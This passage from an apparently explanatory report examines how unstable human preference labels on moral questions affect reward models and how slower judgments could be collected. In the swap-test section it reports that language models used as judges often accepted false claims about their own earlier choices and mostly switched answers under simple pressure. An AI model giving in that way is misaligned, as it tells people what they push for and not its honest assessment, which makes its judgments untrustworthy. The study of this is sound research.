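The more consistent half of annotators also gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering for consistency partly replaces lenient annotators with strict ones. In simulated panels of five, 17 prompts got a different verdict when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 did when only the less consistent half could. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the result, but it doesn't establish which half was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering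 would improve a reward model.

They also found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A client therefore can't avoid unstable labels by recruiting a particular kind of person.

### Four kinds of response

An inconsistent rating can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each example, one person rated the same answer more than once.

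| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | She has no preference but has to give a rating | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and treat the answer with caution |
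| Measurement artifact | She misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen for inattention |
| Genuine preference | She has a real attitude, though it may not have settled yet | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection is a bad person got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The researchers selected 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had rated the same answer at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. Because this selection excluded people who gave steady ratings, where most genuine preferences should be found, the result doesn't mean that only one in 44 of all ratings is genuine.

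The 44 cases also provide little evidence about moral judgment. Only four involved ethical or political values, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified three of those as constructed and one as genuine. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, but they considered the topic when classifying each case, so their method partly produced this pattern.

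The distinction is still useful for the debt question. One rater picks answer A this week because she is thinking of the wife, and answer B next week because she is thinking of the husband's privacy. Another doesn't care, clicks at random, and also happens to pick each answer once. With only two labels from each, a client can't tell the two raters apart, but more repeats might help. If the first rater chooses A 75% of the time, Ghafouri and colleagues would accept that as a weak preference worth training on, as long as her choices don't depend on something irrelevant like the wording.

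### Swapping the answer a rater chose

Wu tested whether raters recognise their own choices. He used a method from research on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has replaced what they chose. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published data. After some of the choices, Wu showed the participant one answer, labelled as her choice, and asked her to explain why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, he showed the answer she had rejected.

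Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned Venus. The participant then saw the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

It is tempting to conclude that these people had no preference to begin with, but their explanations suggest otherwise:

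| What the explanation matched | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer displayed after the swap | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

In 69 of the 182 missed swaps, people gave reasons that fit their original choice, although they didn't object to the answer on the screen. They evidently remembered something about what they had preferred. (AI models did most of this sorting. Wu checked it manually, but the borders between categories are probably less sharp than the table suggests.)

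People may also notice a swap but not mention it, because they assume they clicked the wrong button or because they want to finish. Nine participants who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

More fundamentally, a rater needs memory to recognise her answer, but not to have a stable preference. She might choose A on the debt question and forget that answer's wording a moment later. If she would choose A again every time she saw both answers, her preference is stable, even though she would miss the swap. Conversely, someone who chose by coin flip could notice the swap because she has a good memory.

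The 91% may be too high for moral comparisons. Wu cites an earlier study of moral attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. People probably keep better track of opinions they care about, though many still defended the opposite of what they had just said.

The swap test does measure quite well how much a written justification is worth. Explanations of undetected swaps were as long as explanations of real choices and took as long to write. This fits Haidt's claim that people can justify a verdict fluently however they reached it.

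A client shouldn't run this test on its ordinary labeling projects. Earlier experiments found that people's later choices can shift toward an answer they wrongly believe they chose, so the test could distort the labels that follow. It also involves deceiving workers. A separate study with volunteers, who learn about the swaps at the end, avoids both problems.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the difficulty. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the claim, but some relied on having their earlier reasoning in the conversation. When the conversation included DeepSeek-R1's choice but not its reasoning, the share of false claims it accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most models also gave in to simple pressure. When Wu said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the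 typical model switched about 91% of the time.

### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Wu made each swap after the participant had clicked, so no labels changed, and the 91% is not an error rate for preference data. To see how much wrong labels matter, in a separate experiment he reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the result.

The second column of the table shows how much accuracy the smaller model lost, where accuracy is how often it scored the preferred answer higher on test pairs with intact labels. The last two columns show a separate calculation for a question on which 70% of raters originally chose A.

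| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Share for A in the data | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 50% | 0 |

The calculation helps explain why accuracy is a poor warning sign. Each reversed label weakens the majority for A, so the score gap shrinks, but A keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it hardly changes. In Wu's experiment, the average score gap fell by half when he reversed about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for a larger one.

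He also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts. When half of the labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random, at least as scored by a model trained on the intact labels. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. This model also tended to give longer answers higher scores, even though its labels contained no information, so it would favour a long, tidy answer like B.

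The retests give a rough idea of where real labels fall on this scale. If a rater departs from her usual answer with probability $s$ each time, two of her answers conflict with probability $2s(1-s)$. The 14% of reversals that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found would then imply an $s$ of about 8%, and the 32% of changed preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply 20%. An $s$ of 20% is above the point at which Wu's smaller reward model lost half of its score gap.

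This comparison could be too pessimistic, because developers use larger reward models, which label errors may affect less, and because Anthropic's labels already contained errors before Wu added more. It could also be too optimistic, because people change their answers mostly on close questions, where errors did much more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, he nearly destroyed the signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

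A small score gap can be correct, though. If thoughtful people are torn about the debt question, a reward model should learn that the two answers are close. Unstable labels do harm when they hide a view that raters would settle on if they had the chance.

### Stable views that are still wrong

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. If someone says on Monday that capital punishment is wrong and on Tuesday that it isn't, with no new reason, people find that objectionable, since the two judgments can't both be correct. The same applies to labels. A rater may reasonably prefer a list this week and plain paragraphs next week. But if she picks A and later B because of what they would have the husband do, and has learned nothing new in between, at least one of the labels doesn't record a moral view she can stand by. (Which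 one a developer should train on is a separate problem.)

Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. The man who believes that a wife has no right to know about her husband's money would probably pass all three and may well be the most consistent rater in the pool.

A client that kept only its most stable raters could even make the labels worse, because it might be selecting for simple moral views. In the kidney study, people who based their choices on fewer facts were more stable. Someone who considers only the husband's privacy will contradict herself less often than someone who also thinks about the wife, the debt and the marriage. There was also weak evidence in the study that the more stable participants overstated how many facts they used.

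### A short test protocol

A client could combine the useful parts of these studies in one test, using raters and comparisons from the dataset it wants to assess:

1. Select 600 comparisons that turn on a moral question, spread over as many raters as possible, and a smaller set in which one answer is plainly better.
2. After at least a week, give each comparison back to the rater who labeled it, without her earlier choice. Reverse the positions of the two answers in half of them.
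3. Assign the moral comparisons at random to two groups of 300. One group keeps the original timer and pay. The other has no time limit and hourly pay.
4. Give all raters a "can't tell" option and ask how strongly they prefer their choice. Pay them the same whether or not they repeat their first answer.
5. For some prompts, write two new versions. One changes only the wording, and at least two people should agree that it asks for the same thing. The other changes a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the wife already knows about the debt.

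Two groups of 300 give the client about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% changed answers. It would need more if a few raters had produced most of the labels. The results could then point to different problems:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Raters change many answers even where one is plainly better | Carelessness or guessing |
| They change mainly the moral answers | Close questions, or no settled view |
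| They change more answers when the positions are reversed | A habit of choosing one side |
| They change more answers without a time limit and with hourly pay | The original conditions affected the labels |
| New wording changes their answers more than an exact repeat does | A reaction to phrasing |
| The new fact about the wife makes no difference | They weren't weighing her interest in knowing |

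Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that the basic test, which repeats 5% of labels, adds about 5% to the cost, or $250 on a $5,000 project at 50 cents a label. Checking different wordings and retesting a larger share of labels costs more, mainly because someone has to write equivalent wordings.

The suggested test repeats 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items in between. That is enough to spot someone who clicks at random, but too few to rank raters. With 20 repeats, a rater who would agree with herself 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from about 62% to 98%. The client should therefore use the results to judge the dataset, not to suspend individual raters. A rater who knows she could lose her job for changing her mind also has a good reason to keep notes on her first answers.

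## Whether a new round of labels would correct the old one

Developers collect preference labels in rounds and train or retrain a reward model after each one. If the first labels record snap judgments, a second round collected under the same conditions will record more of them. The new labels will come closer to raters' considered opinions only if something has changed, such as their quick reactions, the guidelines, or the time raters have to think.

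### Random and systematic error

Suppose a user asks whether to report a friend at work who adds an hour to his timesheet every week. Answer A advises her to be loyal and say nothing. Answer B advises her to talk to him, and to report him if he carries on. Under a tight timer, 70% of raters choose A. If they had time to think about who pays for the extra hours, only 45% would. (These figures are invented.)

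Call the first figure the quick share, $q$, and the second the considered share, $c$. A developer who collects $n$ independent labels under the timer gets an estimate $\hat{p}$. Its average squared distance from the considered share has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{p} - c)^2] = (q - c)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

The first part is systematic error, which doesn't depend on $n$. The second is random error, which shrinks as the developer collects more labels. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 0.5 points with 10,000. Both estimates center on 70%, which is 25 points away from what raters would choose after reflection.

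Once the developer has four labels, the systematic part of the error is the larger part. Four independent raters who had all thought the question through would also typically miss the considered share by about 25 points, because there are so few of them, so their labels would be about as accurate on this question as a million hurried ones.

The reward model also learns the wrong order. A 70% share for A gives a fitted score gap of +0.85 in A's favor, while a 45% share would give −0.20. Training would therefore push the assistant toward advising people to say nothing, even though a small majority of raters would reject that advice if they thought about it.

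If the developer discards the first 1,000 labels and collects 1,000 new ones, even the random error stays the same. Pooling the two rounds reduces the standard error to 1.0 points, but the pooled estimate is still centered on 70%. The two rounds will also agree closely, which a developer could easily mistake for confirmation. If the second round comes out at 71%, that is good evidence of what raters choose under that timer, but it doesn't help show what they would choose without it.

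The better-controlled experiments on time pressure found average shifts of about ten points at most, which is smaller than the 25-point gap. If hurry shifts choices ten points toward A, it reverses the order only where 50% to 60% of hurried raters choose A. If 80% choose A in a hurry and 70% would after reflection, the reward model learns the right order but exaggerates the reward gap (1.39 instead of 0.85). So the resampling argument is strongest for close moral questions and for long answers that raters don't have time to read, though the experiments didn't test such answers.

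### When considered opinion changes

Opinions also change between rounds. Suppose that over a few years people become less tolerant of padded timesheets, and the considered share for A falls from 45% to 35%, while the share for A in quick answers falls by a quarter as much.

| | First round | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| Share for A under the timer | 70% | 67.5% |
| Share for A after reflection | 45% | 35% |
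| Distance between them | 25 points | 32.5 points |
| Score gap fitted to quick labels | +0.85 | +0.73 |
| Score gap that reflection would give | −0.20 | −0.62 |

With 1,000 labels in each round, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 2 points, so the developer could not reliably distinguish a fall of 2.5 points from chance variation. About one time in nine, the new round would show a rise in support for A. With 10,000 labels per round, the standard error is about 0.65 points, and the developer would almost certainly detect the fall.

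However, detecting it could make matters worse. The labels would be further from considered opinion than before, but the developer would see them move in the same direction as public opinion and might conclude that regular retraining keeps the model up to date.

If only a quarter of each change in raters' reflective judgment ever carries over to their quick judgment, no number of new rounds will correct the labels. Even if every rater came to reject A on reflection, the share choosing A quickly would fall by only 11 points, to about 59%, and the reward model would still score A higher.

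The outlook is better if quick reactions do catch up, but slowly. Suppose the quick share closes a tenth of its remaining distance to the considered share of 35% each year. It would then reach 50% after about eight years, and later rounds would put the answers in the right order. Whether a new round can correct an old one therefore depends partly on how far people's quick reactions follow changes in their moral views, which is an empirical question.

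### How quick reactions have changed since 2007

The largest body of evidence comes from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of their attitudes to social groups. In an *Implicit Association Test* (IAT), a person sorts pictures and words with two keys as fast as possible. In one part of the body-weight test, thin people share a key with good words, and in another they share a key with bad words. A person who sorts faster in the first part is counted as having an implicit preference for thin people. Participants also report their preference on a seven-point scale, and psychologists call this reported preference an explicit attitude.

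Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed more than 7.1 million tests taken by Americans between 2007 and 2020. Implicit bias about sexuality fell by 65%, about race by 26% and about skin tone by 25%. Implicit bias about age, disability and body weight barely changed. Explicit bias fell on all six topics, least for age (22%) and most for race (98%).

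So quick reactions can change, but they lagged well behind what people said about themselves, and on some topics they didn't follow. For race, the implicit measure fell about a quarter as much as the explicit one. This matches the invented example only by coincidence, because each percentage is relative to its own starting point on a different scale.

The trend then turned. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, a working paper, added 2.5 million American respondents from 2021 to 2024:

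| Topic | Explicit bias, 2007–2024 | Implicit bias, 2007–2024 | Explicit bias, 2021–2024 | Implicit bias, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | −86% | −61% | +10% | +9% |
| Race | −102% | −24% | +79% | +6% |
| Skin tone | −66% | −12% | +108% | +13% |
| Age | −33% | +1% | +3% | +4% |
| Disability | −42% | +8% | +9% | +5% |
| Body weight | −33% | +13% | +11% | +4% |

The largest percentages in the table reflect small changes. Explicit skin-tone bias more than doubled after 2021, but only from 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from −3 to +3. A fall of more than 100% means that the average preference passed the neutral point. Body weight is probably the most useful row for someone assessing labels, because people reported less bias over the 18 years while their reaction times showed more. A developer that measured only reaction times would have concluded that opinion was becoming more biased.

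Quick reactions don't always lag behind stated attitudes. In an exploratory analysis, Charlesworth and colleagues found that implicit bias on most topics began to rise around the middle of 2020, while explicit bias on race, skin tone, disability and body weight began to rise about a year later. On sexuality, the two began to rise within a month of each other.

Some of these movements are brief. Dolan (2024), in *Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 triggered rapid but fleeting decline*, describes a study in which implicit racial bias dropped quickly after the protests and then rose again, while explicit bias showed no similar drop. For race, part of the turn in 2020 may be a rebound from this dip, though that wouldn't explain the turn for body weight. A developer who collected labels on racial topics in June 2020 could have recorded a reaction that was gone by the next round.

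Forecasts based on data up to 2020 predicted that implicit bias about sexuality would fall by another 44% by the end of 2024, but it rose by 9%. A developer therefore can't assume that quick reactions will keep changing as they have so far.

### What reaction-time tests measure

This matters for labels only if the IAT measures something like a rater's quick moral reaction, and psychologists disagree about what it measures. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, an essay on the race IAT, describes the test as a measure of automatic attitudes, such as the association of "good" and "bad" with White and Black Americans.

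A common complaint is that a person's score can change a good deal from one test to the next. Charlesworth and Banaji answer that this is mainly a problem for claims about individuals, because averaging over many people removes much of the measurement error. That is a fair defence of their trends, but averaging removes only random error, as with the labels. If the test measures something other than attitudes, averaging millions of results won't correct the error.

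Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, defends the test on different grounds. He argues that some of the objections are damning only if one expects attitudes to be as stable as a person's height. He thinks attitudes depend on context and reflect both personal and cultural forces. If he is right, implicit bias could fall partly because of changes in what people have recently seen and heard, even if they haven't rethought anything.

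Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argue that researchers usually do better to ask people directly, and that much of the enthusiasm for implicit measures comes from misconceptions about the weaknesses of self-reports. The psychologist David Moreau objected that a measure needs to be stable over time only if the thing it measures is stable. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’*, maintain that self-reports have three clear advantages. Moreau's objection also applies to labels, since a rater who changes her answer may be reporting a settled view unreliably or an unsettled view reliably.

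Preference labels resemble self-reports in that a rater who clicks on answer A knows what she is choosing, whereas an IAT score is a difference in speed that a person may not notice. Her label may therefore follow the explicit trends more closely than the implicit ones. But ticking a box on a website isn't a considered judgment, so the explicit trends can't substitute for the considered share in the worked example.

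The evidence is also about Americans' attitudes to social groups, whereas raters live all over the world. The participants chose to visit the site or came because of a school or work assignment. Of those who took the tests between 2007 and 2024, 67% were women, 71% were White and 81% were college-educated. *Global stability and change in explicit and implicit social group attitudes (2009–2019)* (Charlesworth, Kurdi and Mair, 2025), which covers 1.4 million people in 33 countries, reports a 36% fall in implicit bias about sexuality but no lasting change for race. Nobody has tracked quick reactions to padded timesheets or hidden debts. A developer should therefore expect quick answers to follow moral change on only some topics, and it can't tell in advance which ones.

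### New guidelines, new raters and new prompts

Two rounds can also differ because the developer changed something, most directly the guidelines. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term *alignment discretion* for annotators' freedom to decide which answer is better when principles conflict or don't settle the matter. In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. One annotator puts accuracy first, another wants to send the user to a doctor, and a third wants to reduce the user's anxiety. Each prefers a different answer, although all three annotators accept all three principles.

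Buyl and colleagues measured this discretion in Anthropic's public preference data and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, and concluded that annotators had too much of it and often used it arbitrarily. A guideline that ranks the principles would reduce this discretion. If the new guidelines tell raters to consider people outside the conversation, the share for A on the timesheet question might fall from 70% to 50% in a single round, with the same timer and pay.

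That could be a real correction. It may work because it directs hurried raters' attention, which in some experiments had more effect than extra time. It may also work because raters apply the rule without agreeing with it, in which case the labels reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the guidelines. Either way, the developer would be wrong to report the fall as a change in raters' moral views.

New raters can have a similar effect. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, asked a panel of people to judge several moral dilemmas again after eight years and found no overall change. A more recent sample of people matched for age was more willing to sacrifice one person to save others. So public opinion seems to have shifted because younger generations think differently, while the people already in the panel stayed put on average.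 (Some of them may have changed in opposite directions, which an average would hide.)

A vendor can produce such a shift within months by recruiting elsewhere. Suppose 50% of younger raters choose A on the timesheet question and 75% of older raters do. If the share of younger raters grows from 20% to 60%, the overall share for A falls from 70% to 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind. To correct for this, Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted each month's respondents to the same mix of gender, race, education, age and politics. A developer could do the same if the vendor supplied these details about its raters, but reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as whether a rater has ever been a manager.

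New prompts and answers make two rounds even harder to compare. If the user in the new round asks about a friend who steals medicine from a hospital, raters will choose B more often, and with good reason. A less visible problem arises because developers often compare answers from their latest model. If the first round taught that model to write answers like A, many pairs in the second round will contain two such answers. Raters will then have few chances to choose an answer like B, so the first round's mistake can prevent the labels that would correct it.

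The simplest safeguard is to include a few hundred comparisons from the old round, word for word, in the new one. If the developer gives them to a similar group of raters with the old instructions and time limit, any change beyond random error reflects a change in quick reactions. If it gives them to a second group with the new instructions, the difference between the groups shows the effect of those instructions. To measure how far these quick reactions are from considered judgment, the developer would also need some raters to judge the same items under better conditions.

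### Earlier answers, later answers or neither

When a rater chooses A in the first round and B in the second, the developer has to decide what to do with the two labels. Keswani and colleagues found such conflicts within days in their kidney study, and they ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some combination.

Developers often decide by default whether new labels correct old ones, through their choice of training data. Training on only the newest labels treats the later answer as correct. Pooling the rounds averages them, and the average may not represent anyone's view. If 70% chose A in the first round and 55% in an equally large second round, the pooled share is 62.5%, with a score gap of 0.51. The pooled share would be a good estimate if raters' opinions had not changed between rounds. It would be partly out of date if they had learned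 something in between, and partly noise if they had become careless.

Keswani and colleagues argue that which answers a developer should use depends on why participants changed. If participants came to rely on fewer facts, the developer should prefer their earlier answers if they were tired, and their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Other participants never settled into a steady way of deciding. The developer could keep giving them cases until they do, or could accept that they think each case through separately, use their current answers, and show them where they have contradicted themselves.

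The same reasoning applies to a rater who moved from A to B on the timesheet question:

| Why she changed her answer | Which answer to train on |
|---|---|
| She realised that her colleagues' bonuses shrink when he pads his hours | The later one |
| She began to pick whichever answer was longer | The earlier one |
| A reviewer marked her down for choosing A | The earlier one, if she gave it freely |
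| She guessed both times | Neither |
| She finds the question close and leans different ways on different days | Both, as evidence of a small score gap |

All five explanations leave the same record, an A followed by a B. Keswani and colleagues conclude that why an individual changed can't be determined even from repeated choices over time, and they call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices. Technical methods don't get around it, because a developer has to know whether people have learned something before it can pick a method. It makes sense to give recent choices more weight if they have, and to make training less sensitive to noisy labels if they haven't.

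### What would count as moral learning

Choices alone can at least show whether a group's changes last. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* describes two sociological models of attitude change: *active updating*, in which changes persist, and *settled dispositions*, in which people eventually return to a baseline.

A developer can tell these apart by asking a third time. Suppose a rater has a settled disposition and picks A with a fixed probability $p$ on each occasion, independently of her other answers. Her chance of switching between the first two answers is $2p(1-p)$. Her chance of switching and then repeating the second answer is

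$$p(1-p)^2 + p^2(1-p) = p(1-p)$$

which is exactly half as large. The result doesn't depend on $p$, so it also holds for a pool of raters with very different leanings. If nobody has really changed her mind, half of those who switched should repeat their second answer and the other half should go back to their first.

Suppose 200 raters switched answers on the second test, and 130 of them, or 65%, repeated their second answer on the third. If everyone who really changed her mind repeats her new answer, and the rest follow the settled pattern, in which half repeat it by chance, then about 60 of the 200 made a lasting change. The developer still couldn't tell those 60 from the roughly 70 who repeated their second answer by chance. It would also overestimate the number of lasting changes if raters remembered their latest answer, or if a bad mood lasted from the second test to the third.

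On most topics, lasting change seems to be less common than temporary change. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* compared the two models on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior. The results were complex but fitted somewhat better with settled dispositions, where changes are mostly temporary. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that this conclusion comes from panels that followed people for only a short time, and that longer panels show changes after major life transitions. A rater who has since lost her job after reporting someone may well have changed her mind permanently. But most differences between answers given a few months apart are probably temporary, which is a reason not to prefer the later answer automatically.

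A lasting change can still have nothing to do with morality. A rater who has worked out what the reviewers want will choose B every time from then on. To show that she learned something about the case, a developer would need other evidence:

- She can name what she overlooked before, such as the effect on her colleagues' bonuses.
- Her answer depends on it. If the friend works alone and bills nobody for the extra hour, she goes back to A.
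- She applies it elsewhere, for example to a friend who lets a flatmate pay his share of the bills.
- She still prefers B when she is rested and has nothing to lose by choosing A.
- When she sees both of her answers side by side, she says that the first was a mistake.

The first and last items require the labeler's own words, which a preference label doesn't include. Keswani and colleagues also recommend collecting people's reasons and asking them directly what the AI should learn from their choices. Her explanation alone isn't enough, because people can fluently defend a choice they never made. Her reasons are more convincing when they match her choices on the altered cases.

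Even a rater who meets every item on the list may have changed for the worse. Someone could become convinced that loyalty to friends outweighs any duty to an employer, explain this clearly, apply it consistently, and stand by it for years. Some of the rise in explicit bias after 2021 could likewise come from people who thought about the matter and sincerely changed their views. The list helps separate a change of mind from noise, but before calling the change learning, a developer also has to judge that the new reason is good, which can't be done by counting labels from either round.

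## Ways to collect slower moral judgments and what they cost

A developer that doubts its moral labels can slow raters down in several ways, some of which cost almost nothing. The table gives each method's rough price for one comparison like the question about the hidden debt, at $15 an hour and excluding the vendor's fee. The times are assumptions, except for guided reflection, where 30 crowd workers in one study took an average of 32 minutes over two short texts.

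| Method | Rater's time per label | Cost | Failing it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary timed comparison | 2 min | $0.50 | – |
| "I cannot decide" answer | 2 min | $0.50 | Forced guesses |
| Hourly pay without a hard timer | 5 min | $1.25 | Unread text, and pay lost by thinking |
| Second answer after a delay | 5 + 3 min | $2.00 | Slips, guesses and passing moods |
| Written reasons | 10 min | $2.50 | Overlooked considerations |
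| Guided reflection | 16 min | $4.00 | Views the rater hasn't worked out |
| Group deliberation | 20 min | $5.00, plus a moderator | Ignorance of how others see the case |

### An "I cannot decide" answer

Suppose 100 raters see the two answers about the debt. Of these, 49 prefer A, 21 prefer B and 30 can't decide. If the form requires a choice and the 30 split evenly, A's share is 64% and the fitted score gap is 0.58. With an "I cannot decide" button, the developer can leave the 30 out, which raises the share to 70% and the gap to 0.85. It can also count each of them as half a vote for A and half for B, which brings the share back to 64% without depending on how the 30 would have guessed.

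How to treat an undecided response depends on why the rater couldn't decide. If the rater found the case balanced, the score gap between the two answers should be small, but if they ran out of time before the end of answer B, their indecision isn't evidence of anything. The button for undecided raters therefore needs a follow-up question with options such as "too close to call", "I'd need to know more about the couple" and "I didn't finish reading".

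Raters shouldn't lose pay for using the button, but if the vendor pays the full per-item fee when they use it, pressing it becomes the quickest way to earn that fee. Including a few comparisons in which one answer is plainly worse can help identify raters who press the button without reading, and it doesn't penalise anyone's moral views.

### Hourly pay without a hard timer

Without a hard timer, raters can read at their own pace, which can vary a lot. *Label from Somewhere*, the study behind the 32-minute figure, paid participants £9 an hour, and they took from 10 to 67 minutes to complete the same task. A hard limit at the average would have stopped the slower participants before they finished.

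Everyone in the study worked on the same terms, so the study doesn't test whether hourly pay made anyone more careful. Hourly workers can also work slowly without thinking, so hourly pay is probably most useful combined with other methods. A vendor that asks for written reasons but keeps a five-minute limit will mostly get short reasons.

### A second answer after a delay

A rater can judge the same comparison again some days later, without seeing her first answer. She needs enough time on at least one of the two occasions, because under the same tight timer she may only repeat her first hurried reaction.

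Suppose a rater answers the same question twice, and gives her usual answer 80% of the time. Her two answers agree in 68% of cases, and 94% of those matching pairs reflect her usual answer (0.64/0.68). A developer that keeps only matching pairs gets cleaner labels, but pays for about 2.9 judgments per label it keeps. It also discards close questions more often than easy ones, which makes raters seem to agree more than they do. Counting a conflicting pair as half a vote for each answer avoids this.

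A delay alone doesn't seem to change the average moral rating much. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For some of the acts, participants then chatted with a bot about something other than morality. Their average rating of these acts was 5.58 on a nine-point scale at first, 5.55 straight after the chat and 5.38 two weeks later. None of the changes was significant, though individuals may have moved in opposite directions. Six of the 53 did not return for the last round, so a developer also has to expect some missing second answers.

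### Written reasons and itemised scores

Writing can make a rater notice something she had missed. One participant in *Label from Somewhere* called a job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection objected that it asked for native English speakers, which could exclude bilingual people with perfect English.

Many written reasons are hard to use, though. Another participant highlighted a word in a skincare advertisement and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", so it's unclear whether she approved. A third liked a passage but didn't say so because she thought it was obvious. If a rater writes "he should be honest with her" about the debt, the developer still can't tell whether she would reject answer B if the wife had asked not to see the statements.

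A scoring sheet makes reasons easier to compare. For the debt question, it might award points for avoiding deception, considering the wife and respecting the husband's privacy. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether itemised scoring beats direct comparison, though on legal work rather than moral questions. They had an AI model write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored the documents against expert-written criteria or compared them in pairs. Fifty-one lawyers took part.

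Lawyers who compared two documents directly picked the one of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while itemised scores ranked it higher in 54.2% of pairs (counting ties as half). A direct comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes. Scoring one document took a median of 4.73 minutes, so scoring both documents in a pair would take about nine and a half.

But in 99.3% of the pairs, the document intended to be better was also longer. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again, after replacing the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the better one. The share of choices favouring the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of its original advantage over chance is associated with length. This isn't necessarily all bias, since longer documents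 may also contain more useful analysis.

The legal study gives us reason not to assume that scoring sheets improve moral labels, but it gives little support to fast comparison, because a rater who prefers answer B because it looks thorough would also be quick and decisive. A sheet may still be worth its cost when the developer wants to know which factors a rater considered.

### Guided reflection before labeling

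*Label from Somewhere* calls its method *reflexive annotating*. Participants first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them. They then rated the fairness of the job and skincare advertisements, marked the passages that mattered, tagged each with a part of their identity, and explained the connection. A rater answering the debt question might realise she is thinking of her own father, who hid his debts.

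Some participants drew on discrimination they had experienced, while others tried to imagine it and admitted how little they knew. Their tags were less reliable than their written comments. One woman criticised an advertisement mainly for excluding people on low incomes but tagged her comment "gender". The study had no comparison group, and the researchers deliberately chose texts full of cues about fairness, so it doesn't show how often reflection would change an ordinary label.

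Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a chatbot to guide the reflection and measured whether the resulting conversation helped predict people's choices. Their system works in five steps:

1. It selects a few cases that differ from each other as much as possible, and the participant explains her verdict on each.
2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider.
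3. She explains why these features do or don't matter to her. If her view has changed, she can go back to the first step.
4. The system finds the new case on which the model is least certain of her verdict and asks her about it. A case with predicted odds of 55 to 45 comes before one with odds of 95 to 5.
5. The model reads the whole conversation and predicts her verdicts on further cases.

For the debt question, the second step might produce a message like "You seem to care whether the answer helps hide something. Would it matter if the wife had to help repay the debt?"

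The researchers tried this in two small studies. In one, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game treated its neighbours respectfully, for example by staying out of their orchards. In the other, nine people decided whom a driverless car should endanger, in dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine experiment. After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 cases, 20 of which were used to test the predictions.

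| | Farming game | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Average time in dialogue | 15 min 57 s | 18 min 28 s |
| Average time to label 50 cases | 13 min 37 s | 11 min 51 s |
| Time per label, dialogue included | 35 s | 36 s |
| Time per label, dialogue excluded | 16 s | 14 s |
| Accuracy with the dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with written explanations but no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
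| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

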